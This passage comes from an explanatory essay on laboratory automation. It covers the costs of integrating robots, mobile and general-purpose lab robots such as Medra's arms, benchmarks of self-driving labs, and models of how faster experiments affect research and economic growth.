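The test would also have to measure the cost of running each procedure afterwards. Suppose an agent cuts F from $150,000 to $15,000, but someone has to watch the machine, which raises the automated cost per sample from $5 to $20. The laboratory would then break even at 1,500 samples instead of 600. That is far fewer than the 6,000 needed when F is $150,000, but still too many for most of the long tail.

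If integration had become ten times cheaper without costly supervision, further evidence would be laboratories starting to automate procedures they expected to run only several hundred times.

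## What mobile and general-purpose robots would add

Cheaper integration would help laboratories automate procedures that machines can already carry out. Much of the remaining work requires manual skill or takes place where fixed machines can't reach, and general-purpose robots could add the most by doing those tasks.

### The work that machines leave to people

| Work | Why it is hard to automate |
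| --- | --- |
| Unpacking and loading supplies | Packages come in many shapes, and clear liquids look alike |
| Animal work and dissection | Every animal is different, and a mistake can kill it |
| Handling delicate tissue | Tissue slips, stretches and tears, so the right force keeps changing |
| Building one-off apparatus | The experiment may be over before an engineer could automate it |
| Repairs | Faults vary, and many are inside a machine |
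| Field sampling | The samples are on farms, in rivers or in patients |

Some of this work remains even in highly automated laboratories. People loaded the machines in the GPT-5 experiment, and they still do at the A-Lab. Scientific American describes a $1 million automated system that the Innovative Genomics Institute uses to isolate gut microbes from cattle. The system needs only one automation engineer and one microbiologist, but someone must first collect samples from the herd.

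People also notice problems that machines miss. Zhu, Huang and colleagues write in *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) that a spill, a misplaced vial or an oddly shaped piece of glassware can make a robotic workflow fail. Robots also have trouble recognising when a liquid starts to boil or crystals begin to form, which a chemist can easily see.

One-off apparatus may be easier to automate in some fields than in others. In September 2026, MIT announced a robotic laboratory that both assembles and runs optics experiments (MIT Physics, *Robotic lab sets up and runs optics experiments on demand*, 2026). Optics suits this kind of automation because many experiments are new arrangements of the same lenses, mirrors and lasers.

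### Implanting a lens in a mouse's brain

Neuroscientists who want to see how a mouse's brain keeps track of hunger or temperature implant a tiny lens in it. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) describes the operation through Grace Chahyadinata, a graduate student at Harvard who has done it hundreds of times. It goes roughly like this:

1. Anaesthetise the mouse.
2. Fix its head in a frame, with a metal bar on each side of the skull and the front teeth hooked over a third bar.
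3. Find the bregma, a point where two seams of the skull meet, and use it to estimate where the target lies in the brain.
4. Correct the estimate for the shape of this particular skull.
5. Drill through the bone and insert the lens.

The experiment fails if the mouse's head is a few millimetres out of place. Beginners can take so long over the second step that the anaesthetic wears off, and they have to carry the mouse back for another dose. Getting the head into the frame can take half an hour.

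A motor could probably lower the lens more steadily than a hand. Fitting a limp animal into the frame and judging how its skull differs from the last one are harder to automate. Chahyadinata has trouble explaining the fourth step to an undergraduate she is training, and says that sometimes "you just see it", so an engineer has no explicit rule to program.

She also works partly by feel, which robots do poorly. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that the human hand has about 15,000 sensors. None of the main general models for controlling robots released up to 2024 used touch. Some newer robots do, including a humanoid from Figure with sensors in its fingertips.

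### Mobile robot chemists

Andrew Cooper of the University of Liverpool told Chemistry World that adding an instrument to a hardwired automated system can take a year and is expensive. His group therefore left the instruments where they were and put a robot arm on a wheeled base that could drive between them.

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and Gusev, 2020) describes a robot that did 688 experiments in eight days to find a better catalyst for making hydrogen from water with light. Software used Bayesian optimisation to search ten variables, and the best mixtures were six times as active as the first ones. The robot could reach an instrument anywhere in the room, but the system could do only one type of reaction and had only one way to measure the result.

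The group's next system did more varied chemistry. *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that carried samples from a commercial synthesis machine to an NMR spectrometer and a mass spectrometer. People could use both instruments between the robots' visits. The group added a motorised door to the synthesis machine, and the mass spectrometer had an attachment for receiving samples from robots, but the equipment was otherwise unmodified. The robots could locate themselves to within 0.12 millimetres and made no placement errors.

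In one experiment, the system worked for almost four days, with people only restocking it. It tried to make six compounds, classified five attempts as successful, repeated those on a larger scale and used the products in further reactions. Chemists had chosen the reactions and written the rules for what counted as success. One product had formed an unexpected ring and had the same mass as the intended molecule. The software checked the final products only by mass spectrometry, which could not distinguish the two, and a person found the ring in the NMR data.

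The workflow took more than a year to develop and debug, so mobile robots did not remove the delay that Cooper complained about. They probably made later changes easier, though. When the chemists wanted to run light-driven reactions, they set up a commercial photoreactor as another stop for the robot instead of building it into the synthesis machine.

The system in *An all-round AI-Chemist with a scientific mind* divides the work in a similar way. One mobile robot carries vials between 14 workstations, which do the delicate handling, such as dispensing powder to within a tenth of a milligram. The robot therefore does not need to be very dexterous.

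The Japanese LabDroid Maholo stays in one place, but its two arms let it use tools made for people. It can do a fairly wide range of lab work, and researchers have used it to search for better conditions for growing cells, though people still had to program the procedure.

### Medra's hundred arms

Medra, a San Francisco start-up, is trying to make the handling general as well. Its founder, Michelle Lee, told Nautilus that scientists use 8,000 to 10,000 kinds of instrument and that companies have automated only a few hundred. She said an ordinary centrifuge costs about $2,000 and an automated one $80,000. Medra therefore buys standard industrial arms and writes software that lets them use the ordinary instruments.

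Medra's arms have cameras near their grippers, so they do not depend entirely on recorded positions. Before an arm loads a centrifuge, for example, it checks the rotor's angle so that it can balance the tubes. If an arm fails to pick up a pipette, the system detects the failure and alerts someone.

Medra says it built its main laboratory in 77 days and opened it in April 2026. Core Memory's *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab* describes about a hundred robotic arms, each next to a different instrument, and a small mobile robot that brings them supplies. Five customers had experiments scheduled there. The drug company Genentech has signed an agreement with Medra, according to Bloomberg's *Medra Raises $52 Million to Speed Drug Discovery With AI Robots* (2025).

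More than 85% of Medra's customers ask for something the company has never done before. That is promising if Medra can serve them quickly, but the figure does not measure how many hours Medra's 45 employees spend on each new request.

Medra's best-known claim is about the share of instruments its robots can operate, which Medra (2025) put at "up to 70%". In 2026, R&D World cited Lee as saying that the robots could operate more than 75% of the instruments scientists already use. Core Memory reports that Medra could reach 75% if it succeeds, compared with about 5% for standard automation. All these figures come from the company, and Core Memory's wording suggests that 75% is more a goal than a measurement.

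Even if the robots can operate 75% of instruments, they may not be able to do 75% of the work. If a procedure uses five instruments, and each has an independent 75% chance of being one the robots can operate, they could complete the whole procedure without a person's help only about 24% of the time.

The centrifuge comparison also leaves out the cost of the robot. An arm that serves only one centrifuge saves money only if the arm, its cameras and its software together cost less than $78,000. An arm that served several instruments would save more, but samples would sometimes have to wait for it.

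People still unpack and load the supplies at Medra, partly because the robots can't tell one colourless liquid from another. Barcodes could help with bottles that someone has labelled correctly. A job advertisement on Weekday is for a hands-on manager of the laboratory's inventory, equipment and safety.

### How good robots' hands are now

Lee told Nautilus in June 2026 that Medra would switch to humanoids in three years. Goldberg called this "science fiction" and said roboticists were not close to replicating human dexterity. Lee then said robots would need five to 10 years to fully match that dexterity. Nathan Lepora, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, thinks laboratories need good robotic hands rather than humanoids, and that an arm hanging from the ceiling would be enough. He seems right about most bench work, though legs could help in a building with stairs or on rough ground.

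Robots have improved quickly since then. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten household and light industrial tasks.

It succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, using an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking to a goal, which every model could do without trouble. Those four tasks account for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. No model put any laundry into the washing machine. One task required the robot to pour at least 150 millilitres of water through a coffee dripper and allowed it to spill up to 5%. That is at least 7.5 millilitres, enough to fill nearly 190 of the 40-microlitre wells in the Toronto drug screen.

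Scores like these depend on how a model controls the robot. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control its joints directly, but could do real tasks when they supervised a separately trained controller.

Tests on physical robots show similar progress. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test by the robotics company XDOF of 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks and reports that recent gains have been especially fast on precision tasks, but that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

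Goldberg's judgement may therefore soon be out of date. But tasks with T-shirts and toy pianos are only a rough guide to laboratory work. A 41% success rate is far too low for mouse surgery, because a robot can try again after dropping a shirt but not after drilling too deep into an animal.

It is also unclear how much robots need a sense of touch. In late 2025, the company Physical Intelligence trained robots with only cameras and simple grippers to turn a key, spread peanut butter and turn a sock inside out. Benjie Holson, the roboticist who proposed these tasks, had expected some of them to need force sensing. He explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that a person first steers the robot through each task hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings.

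This approach could get around the problem that surgeons can't explain what they do. Laboratories could record operations they already perform, and Chahyadinata alone has done hundreds. But a recording would have to capture whatever she learns by feel, and any practice by the robot itself would use more animals.

### What a general-purpose robot would have to cost

A general-purpose robot could be worth having even if it were slower and cost more to run than a purpose-built machine, because it would need little or no engineering for each new procedure. Playground projects that, if recent progress continues, within a year the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark, for about $12 each. A procedure with ten such tasks would then cost about $120 a sample.

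In the earlier break-even example, integrating the purpose-built machine cost $150,000, and each sample cost $5 by machine or $30 by hand. A robot that costs $120 a sample would be cheaper than the machine for runs of up to about 1,300 samples, but a person would always be cheaper than the robot. If the robot's cost fell to $2 a task, or $20 a sample, it would be cheaper than a person from the first sample and cheaper than the machine for runs of up to 10,000 samples. Most rare procedures would then be worth automating, provided the robot could do them reliably.

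### Better hands or easier experiments

Some people expect varied laboratory work to be done by hand until robots have general manual skill. Ashu Singhal, president of the laboratory-software company Benchling, told R&D World that roughly a third of experiments are repetitive enough to automate in-house and another third suit outside contractors. The rest are one-off experiments that may never repay the cost of automation, so he does not think people will ever fully leave the laboratory. That conclusion assumes that automating each new experiment requires new engineering, a cost that a general-purpose robot would avoid.

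Others would redesign the experiment to suit the machine, as biologists did with sequencing. This approach has the better record so far. Genome centres once used robots to pick bacterial colonies, but flow-cell sequencing made both unnecessary.

But researchers have to accept the new design. Between 2022 and 2024, Lee tried to develop a standard cell-culture machine that Medra could sell to many laboratories. Each laboratory wanted the work done differently, and she ended the trials. A machine that only saves some labour gives scientists much less reason to change their methods than sequencing did, because sequencing offered an enormous fall in cost.

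Redesign suits research in which scientists ask the same question about many similar samples, such as which of a million molecules binds to a protein or which version of an enzyme works fastest. It can also suit a rare experiment if the scientist can turn the result into a form that a standard machine can read, such as a DNA sequence.

Redesigning a procedure to suit a machine works poorly when the material that is hard to handle is also the subject of the research. Cells in a microplate are much easier for a machine to handle than a mouse, but they can't show how a living brain responds when the animal is hungry. Automating surgery, dissection and much field biology therefore depends on more dexterous robots. So does automating early exploratory work, where the method may change every week and there is no settled procedure to redesign.

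Many laboratories could use purpose-built machines to dispense and measure, and general-purpose robots to unpack supplies, load the machines and clear jams. Robots will probably take on that work well before they take on surgery, because they can usually recover from mistakes such as dropping a box of pipette tips.

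## How much faster the automated laboratories are

Developers of automated laboratories have claimed speed-ups from threefold to a thousandfold. In *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* (2026), Brown, Soni and colleagues report that their own system for making and testing electrodes is three times as fast as manual work, and that ARES, which grows carbon nanotubes, raised throughput by up to 100 times. In Axios' *Self-driving labs are the new AI asset* (2024), Abolhasani says such laboratories could speed up the path from discovering a material to manufacturing it by 100 to 1,000 times.

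The first two figures measure work done per day, while Abolhasani's is a forecast about a process that now takes about 20 years. But researchers who study the software usually measure how many experiments it saves.

### Acceleration and enhancement factors

The acceleration factor compares a self-driving laboratory with a reference method, such as choosing experiments at random:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs ÷ experiments the self-driving laboratory needs

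Both have to reach the same result. The enhancement factor instead compares the best results after the same number of experiments:

enhancement factor = self-driving laboratory's best result ÷ reference method's best result

Suppose the chemist in the dye example divides the temperature and the amount of catalyst into much finer steps, which gives thousands of possible recipes. The laboratory searches them twice, once with software choosing each recipe and once with recipes chosen at random. These invented figures are the best yields found so far in each search and the number of experiments it took to first reach them.

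| Experiments | Software | Random search | Enhancement factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 60% | 52% | 1.15 |
| 10 | 70% | 60% | 1.17 |
| 20 | 78% | 66% | 1.18 |
| 40 | 79% | 70% | 1.13 |
| 160 | 80% | 78% | 1.03 |

The software reaches 70% after 10 experiments and random search reaches it after 40, so the acceleration factor is 4. For a target of 60% the factor is 2, and for 78% it is 8. The chemist could truthfully report any of these. A real study of 3D-printed structures has two published acceleration factors, 18 and 56, because it used two targets.

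The enhancement factor has a ceiling because random search gets a typical result on its first try. If the typical recipe yields 50% and the best possible one yields 80%, no software can score above 1.6. A low enhancement factor may therefore mean only that most recipes are fairly good.

### The 2025 benchmarking review

Keith Brown's group at Boston University collected the published comparisons in *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They found 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, of which only 40% measured performance against a reference. The review covers 63 comparisons from 42 studies and lists 33 acceleration factors, which range from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6.

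They say that the factor tends to rise with the number of variables. That is plausible, because each new variable multiplies the possible combinations and random search has no way to concentrate on the good ones. Grouping the 33 values gives weaker support:

| Variables in the search | Acceleration factors | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 |
| 5 to 10 | 13 | 7.4 |

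Searches with four or more variables did gain more than simpler ones, but there is no clear rise after that.

Only seven of the 33 values come from comparisons that the review classes as physical experiments, and three of those are from Brown's own group. The median of the seven is 18. Most of the other 26 come from replaying old data, where the software can choose only experiments that somebody has already done. The highest value, 100, comes from a simulated palladium-film laboratory, where 100 chosen experiments did as well as 10,000 random ones.

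The journal version, published in October 2025, has the same median and range as the August preprint but explains the wide spread of enhancement factors differently. In the preprint, Adesiji and colleagues attributed the spread to differences between the materials. In the journal version, they explain that researchers had used the term "enhancement factor" for two measures. The values are all between 1 and 2 when the term refers to improvement in a material property, as in the dye example, but go as high as 23 when it refers to finding a larger number of good recipes.

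### How a weak reference method inflates the result

Random search looks worse as the target gets harder. If a share p of all recipes is good enough, random search has an even chance of finding one after n experiments, where:

(1 − p)ⁿ = ½

Random search needs 69 experiments for a 50% chance of finding a recipe in the top 1%, and 693 for one in the top 0.1%. If software needs 20 experiments for the first target and 40 for the second, its acceleration factor (the number of random experiments divided by the number the software needs) rises from about 3.5 to 17, even though the software needs twice as many experiments.

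A grid can be an even weaker baseline than random search. Among the 33 values, the 19 comparisons with random search have a median of 5, while the six with grids or similar evenly spread designs have a median of about 35. Most of the experiments in a grid fall in regions that the first few results would have ruled out.

Chemists instead start from recipes that worked for similar molecules and change course when a result surprises them. If a chemist needed 40 experiments to reach the 78% yield, the software's acceleration factor would be 2 instead of 8.

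Few studies compare Bayesian optimisation with human choices. The only one among the 33 gives an acceleration factor of 1.3, for a simulated search with a single variable. Adesiji and colleagues also describe a larger test, without giving an acceleration factor, that used data on a reaction with ten variables. Fifty expert chemists got 15% higher yields than the software in the first five experiments, but the software had overtaken their average by the 15th. The software found the best recipe within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

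People are not always a strong baseline either. In a search for battery electrolytes, a person needed 1.3 times as many experiments as random choice, which in turn needed six times as many as Bayesian optimisation. If both comparisons used the same target, the person needed about eight times as many experiments as Bayesian optimisation.

### Samples per day

The best-known claim of a hundredfold speed-up refers to the number of samples processed per day. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) states that the A-Lab can process 100 to 200 samples a day, 50 to 100 times as many as a person, which implies that a person processes about two. In the 17-day run that made the A-Lab famous, it tested about 21 recipes a day, which would be roughly ten times a person's rate.

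A median acceleration factor of 6 is compatible with a hundredfold rise in throughput over a person, because the first measures how well a laboratory chooses its samples and the second measures how many it handles. A laboratory could choose very well and still handle samples slowly, like the glovebox at Berkeley.

### When the two gains multiply

The time a search takes is roughly:

time = set-up + number of experiments ÷ experiments per day

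Suppose people test random dye recipes by hand, four a day. They need 160 experiments, or 40 days, to reach 78%. A robot tests 20 a day, and software chooses each recipe after the previous result comes in. It reaches 78% in 20 experiments, or one day. The robot's search is 40 times as fast, which is the acceleration factor of 8 multiplied by the fivefold throughput. The chemist who needs only 40 experiments would take 10 days, so the robot is 10 times as fast as the chemist.

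The gain is smaller if the robot gets its speed by running 20 recipes side by side, because the software must choose them all at once. If the search needs three batches, or 60 experiments, the acceleration factor falls to 2.7 and the search is about 13 times as fast.

Set-up can cancel most of the gain. If the robot takes 30 days to prepare, the result arrives after 31 days instead of 40. Benchmarks rarely include this time. Adesiji and colleagues note that benchmarks often leave out even the experiments researchers run to develop the laboratory and decide which ranges to search.

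Choosing experiments well also matters less when throughput is very high. The original dye example had only 45 recipes, so a robot with a 96-well plate could test each one twice in a single batch. Eve's selective screening saved little time for much the same reason.

Brown and colleagues warn that one slow step is enough to lose the benefit of a closed loop. They suggest replacing slow measurements with faster ones that correlate with the real goal. This can work well, but the search is then limited by how well the faster measurement predicts that goal, as in drug screening.

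### Running time, precision and materials

No single number describes a laboratory's performance. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) therefore recommend reporting seven measures: degree of autonomy, running time, throughput, precision, material used, the range of experiments the laboratory can do, and the efficiency of its search.

They want developers to separate what a machine has done from what it could do. AlphaFlow, their group's droplet reactor, could take over 1,200 measurements an hour, but took only about 100 an hour for the slower reactions it was used to study. It could run for a month without stopping for cleaning, but only two days unassisted, because somebody had to replace a chemical that decayed.

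To measure precision, they recommend repeating one experiment with other, randomly chosen experiments in between. Repeating it many times in a row can make a machine look more consistent than it is, because the tubes contain no residue from a different experiment. Precision affects the speed of the search as well as the quality of the data. In their simulations, the software got worse results from the same number of experiments when measurements were noisier, and they argue that high throughput often cannot make up for this. Ginkgo's staff had the same problem before they fixed the stock solutions for GPT-5.

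Measurements of material used should include what the machine uses to clean itself. This can matter a lot for a reactor that makes tiny droplets but flushes its tubes after each one.

Of 17 studies that Volk and Abolhasani examined, 65% did not compare their software with any other method, and 71% gave no figure for precision. Participants at a later workshop, *ThinkFactory 2025* (2025), were still asking for clearer benchmarks. *Return on Experiment* (2026) points out that the usual measures also leave out how much information a laboratory gains for the money it spends. An experiment that rules out half of the possible recipes may be well worth its cost even if its yield is poor.

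### The cases side by side

This table compares the main cases. A "sample" means something different in each row, and some daily figures are averages over a project while others are a machine's capacity, so only large differences mean much.

| Case | Samples per day | Latency | What people still did | How they checked success | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA sequencing (Roche's machine) | Up to 96 genomes | 4 hours, plus preparation | Collected samples, prepared some of the DNA | Repeated reads, known genomes | Finding patients, interpreting genes |
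| Protein crystals at a beamline | 384 crystals a night | Under 10 hours for all, after weeks of preparation | Made and loaded the crystals | Fit to the X-ray data | Proteins that do not crystallise |
| Drug screening | 100,000 to 1 million compounds | About 3 days for a test on cells | Designed the test, followed up hits | Control wells, repeat tests | Tests that predict poorly for patients |
| Eve | Over 10,000 compounds | About 20 hours for yeast growth | Engineered the yeast, prepared solutions | Repeat tests at several doses | Each target needs a new test |
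| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | About 160 mixtures | 20 to 30 hours, with weeks between rounds | Made lysate, wrote protocols, loaded machines | Repeated the best recipes in tubes | Preparation and repairs |
| A-Lab, 2023 | About 21 recipes | Over 4 hours | Loaded powders, fixed jams | X-ray diffraction, later refitted by hand | Identifying the product |
| RoboChem-Flex | About 17 for an 84-minute reaction | 84 minutes, plus analysis | Prepared solutions, purified products | Repeated the best recipes on a larger scale | Solids and multistep reactions |
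| CAMEO at a beamline | About 48 spots | Half an hour | Made the wafer, processed optical data | Built a working memory device | Waiting for beamtime |

Even at the low end of its range, a drug-screening line tests almost 5,000 times as many samples a day as the A-Lab did. But it has one of the longest latencies in the table. If each round depends on the last, it could complete only about two rounds a week, while CAMEO could complete 48 a day. Software that learns from each result is therefore more useful to CAMEO than to a screening line, which gains more from testing everything at once.

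The checks also vary in quality, from a working device to a disputed diffraction pattern. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends separate counts of what a laboratory attempted, reported and confirmed. For the A-Lab, those counts are 57, 40 and 36. The distinction is easy to lose. Brown and colleagues' overview, published a month after the correction, still credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds.

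### Which experiments gain most

Speed gains are largest when the samples are uniform, like DNA fragments with the same adaptors, and when handling is simple, as at a beamline or in a flow reactor. The A-Lab's powders are neither uniform nor simple to handle.

A slow measurement can hold up all the steps before it, but running many measurements in parallel sometimes solves this. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a group that took two hours to test 30 catalysts for converting carbon dioxide this way. The measurement also has to be a valid guide to the real goal, and in drug screening it often is not.

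Finally, the set-up is worthwhile only if many people want the same experiment or one laboratory wants to run it many times. Sequencing is the only case in the table that clearly meets all of these conditions, and its costs also fell the most.

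## Whether faster experiments make research and growth faster

Scientists also spend time planning, raising money, getting approval and waiting for mice to grow up, and a faster laboratory shortens none of this. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. If a share f of the work becomes s times faster, then:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

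| Share of the work that speeds up | That part 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If experiments take half of a project's time, making them instant would only double the project's speed. Speeding up more of the steps helps much more than making a fast step faster. If automation makes steps ten times faster, extending it from 50% to 90% of the work raises the project's overall speed-up from about 1.8 times to about 5.3 times.

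In the GPT-5 protein project, filling and incubating the plates took perhaps one of the six months. If both steps had been instant, the project would have gone only 1.2 times as fast.

### Where a project's time goes

Delays outside the laboratory can be long. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, puts the time from submitting a grant proposal to receiving the award at 12 to 18 months, if the proposal succeeds. Approval for work with people or animals can take many months, and revising a paper for peer review can take years. Blekhman argues a case but does not measure how much of a typical project each delay takes.

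A hypothetical mouse study takes 45 months: 15 for the grant, 3 for approval of the animal work, 9 to breed and age the mice, 6 for laboratory work, 4 for analysis and writing, and 8 for peer review. The grant figure comes from Blekhman's range, and the rest are invented.

| Change | Total time | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory work becomes 10 times faster | 39.6 months | 1.14 |
| Analysis and writing become 10 times faster too | 36 months | 1.25 |
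| Only the grant and peer review speed up, to 1 month and half a month | 23.5 months | 1.91 |
| All of these | 14.5 months | 3.1 |

The faster grant and peer review, which are roughly what Blekhman would like to see, save more time than the robots and the AI combined. If everything speeds up, the mouse work takes nine of the remaining 14.5 months.

But scientists can work on other projects while they wait, so these delays lengthen each project more than they reduce a laboratory's output. If applying for the grant takes two months of actual work, the mouse study takes about 12 months of a scientist's time, including the laboratory work, analysis and writing. The faster laboratory cuts that to 6.6 months, so the scientist could complete 1.8 times as many studies, given enough money and space for mice.

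Some organisations can also remove the delays. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby. This works for a test the company runs repeatedly, but a scientist with an unusual experiment would still need a new approval.

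### How easily one kind of work can replace another

Laboratories can sometimes substitute one kind of work for another. If experiments are cheap, a chemist can try every option instead of planning carefully, and if simulations are good, the chemist can skip some experiments. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one input can more easily replace another.

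Let f be the share of the research budget that pays for the work that becomes s times as productive, and let σ be the elasticity. If the amounts of all the inputs stay the same, the economists' standard formula gives:

gain in output = ((1 − f) + f × s^k)^(1/k), where k = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is 0.5, k is −1, and the formula is the same as Amdahl's law. For any elasticity below 1, there is a ceiling on the gain, however large s becomes. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive it as:

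ceiling = (1 ÷ (1 − f))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| Elasticity (σ) | Ceiling if f is 50% | Ceiling if f is 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 1 | None | None |

The predictions therefore depend heavily on an elasticity that is hard to measure. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) cites estimates of it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields, with a median of about 0.5. These estimates come from comparing research teams with different members, so they are only indirect evidence about machines. Jones adds that computers can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This also suggests a low elasticity.

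Benjamin Jones's model predicts a larger speedup than Amdahl's law because it assumes a laboratory can reallocate its budget. Suppose machines take up a third of the budget and become infinitely productive. With the other inputs fixed, research would go 1.5 times as fast. But the laboratory no longer needs to spend that third on machines, so it can buy 1.5 times as much of everything else, and research goes 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, times as fast. If only half of the machines' work improves, because microscopes, centrifuges and buildings stay as they are, the speedup is 1.44 times.

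Automating more of the tasks that people do has a far larger effect. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of those tasks, research could go up to 4 times as fast. The limit would rise to 10 times if they took over about half, and 225 times if they took over 90%. This is a reason for a laboratory to automate the next manual step before buying a faster version of a machine it already has.

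### Whether better ideas reduce the number of experiments

AI can also speed up research by choosing better experiments. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a book chapter also called *AI in Science*, divide discovery into generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. They multiply the productivity of the four stages, so doubling any one of them doubles overall productivity. This can be reconciled with Amdahl's law if a stage's productivity means how often it succeeds, because the overall success rate is the product of the stages' success rates, while the total time is the sum of their times.

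Suppose each project takes 12 months, including four in the laboratory, and one project in ten succeeds. A success then takes 120 months of work on average. Making the laboratory ten times faster cuts this to 84 months. Doubling the success rate instead cuts it to 60, because it also saves time on planning, approval and writing for projects that would have failed.

There is some evidence that AI can help choose which drugs to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search by Gary Peltz of Stanford University for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a kind of scarring. Peltz chose two drugs, and neither helped in tests on human liver cells. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist system chose three, and two of them helped. With only five drugs, this could be luck. A random choice of three of the five would include both effective drugs 30% of the time.

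In another case, Co-Scientist took two days to propose an explanation of how some bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. A team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade reaching the same explanation. The suggestion could have saved the team years of wrong turns, but they would still have needed experiments to confirm it. Google DeepMind expects testing to become more of a bottleneck in most fields as AI produces more ideas.

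The best-known case for large gains is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei accepts that cells and animals grow at their own speed, that data may be missing, and that laws and human habits change slowly. He expects these limits to hold AI back a great deal at first and less over time. For example, AI might help scientists develop cell tests that can replace animal tests.

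Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new method such as gene editing, drives more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, human or artificial, because the same few people often make several of them and some came much later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial CRISPR system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to use it to edit genes.

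The CRISPR example is only partly convincing, because biologists spent much of that time doing experiments to find out what the system was and how it worked. But the argument does not require every experiment to be faster, because a new method can make a class of experiments unnecessary. Flow-cell sequencing did this for colony picking, and AlphaFold has done it for some work on protein structures.

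More researchers also help only if they can work at the same time without repeating each other. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the factory would let them test many changes at once. Running laboratory experiments side by side helps in a similar way. Amodei thinks most major discoveries in biology are independent enough for different teams to pursue in parallel.

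### From research to economic growth

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. In their model, either people or machines do each task, and producing new ideas requires the same tasks as producing goods. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. If machines became infinitely productive at everything people now do at a computer, which is about a third of the economy, output would rise by just under a fifth.

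Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much productivity would have grown if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used. At least 87% of the growth since then, not counting the effect of having more machines per worker, would have disappeared. The data behind this estimate are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, and they call this measurement "heroic".

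Their forecasts depend mainly on how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless there are tasks that people must always do. Charles Jones's slides from a May talk on *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) raise the nearly 10% figure to 13%. Bayesian Investor's critique, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), forecasts at least 30% by 2040 because it expects AI to automate tasks sooner. The past is a poor guide here because AI is now taking over kinds of work that no earlier machine could do.

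Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that research is the main route to growth. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate that research and development caused only about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in American labour productivity since 1988. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. On these figures, doubling the speed of all research would raise productivity growth to about 2.3% a year, and a tenfold speedup would raise it to 5.5%.

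Their estimate probably understates research's contribution. Companies buy new machines partly because earlier research made them worth buying, but the accounts record much of the benefit as investment. Growth figures also leave out some of the benefits of research. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that decades of extra healthy life could matter more to people than higher output.

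A fairly small change in growth adds up over time. Benjamin Jones considers a rise from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, which after 150 years would make people about 47 times as rich as today instead of 15 times.

Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to automate most ordinary jobs before it fully automates research. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that AI could do only six of them by reasoning alone. The others include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. An AI system with the physical and practical skills for all 14 could do many other jobs.

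There are reasons to expect research to be automated earlier than many other jobs. Researchers are expensive, so replacing them saves more money, and research can tolerate many bad ideas for each good one, while surgery cannot tolerate many mistakes. These reasons apply best to research done on computers. A better reason for laboratory research is that purpose-built machines can automate much of the physical work long before robots can do most manual jobs. A liquid handler, for example, can take over pipetting without being able to do anything else.

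### How far growth could speed up without general-purpose robots

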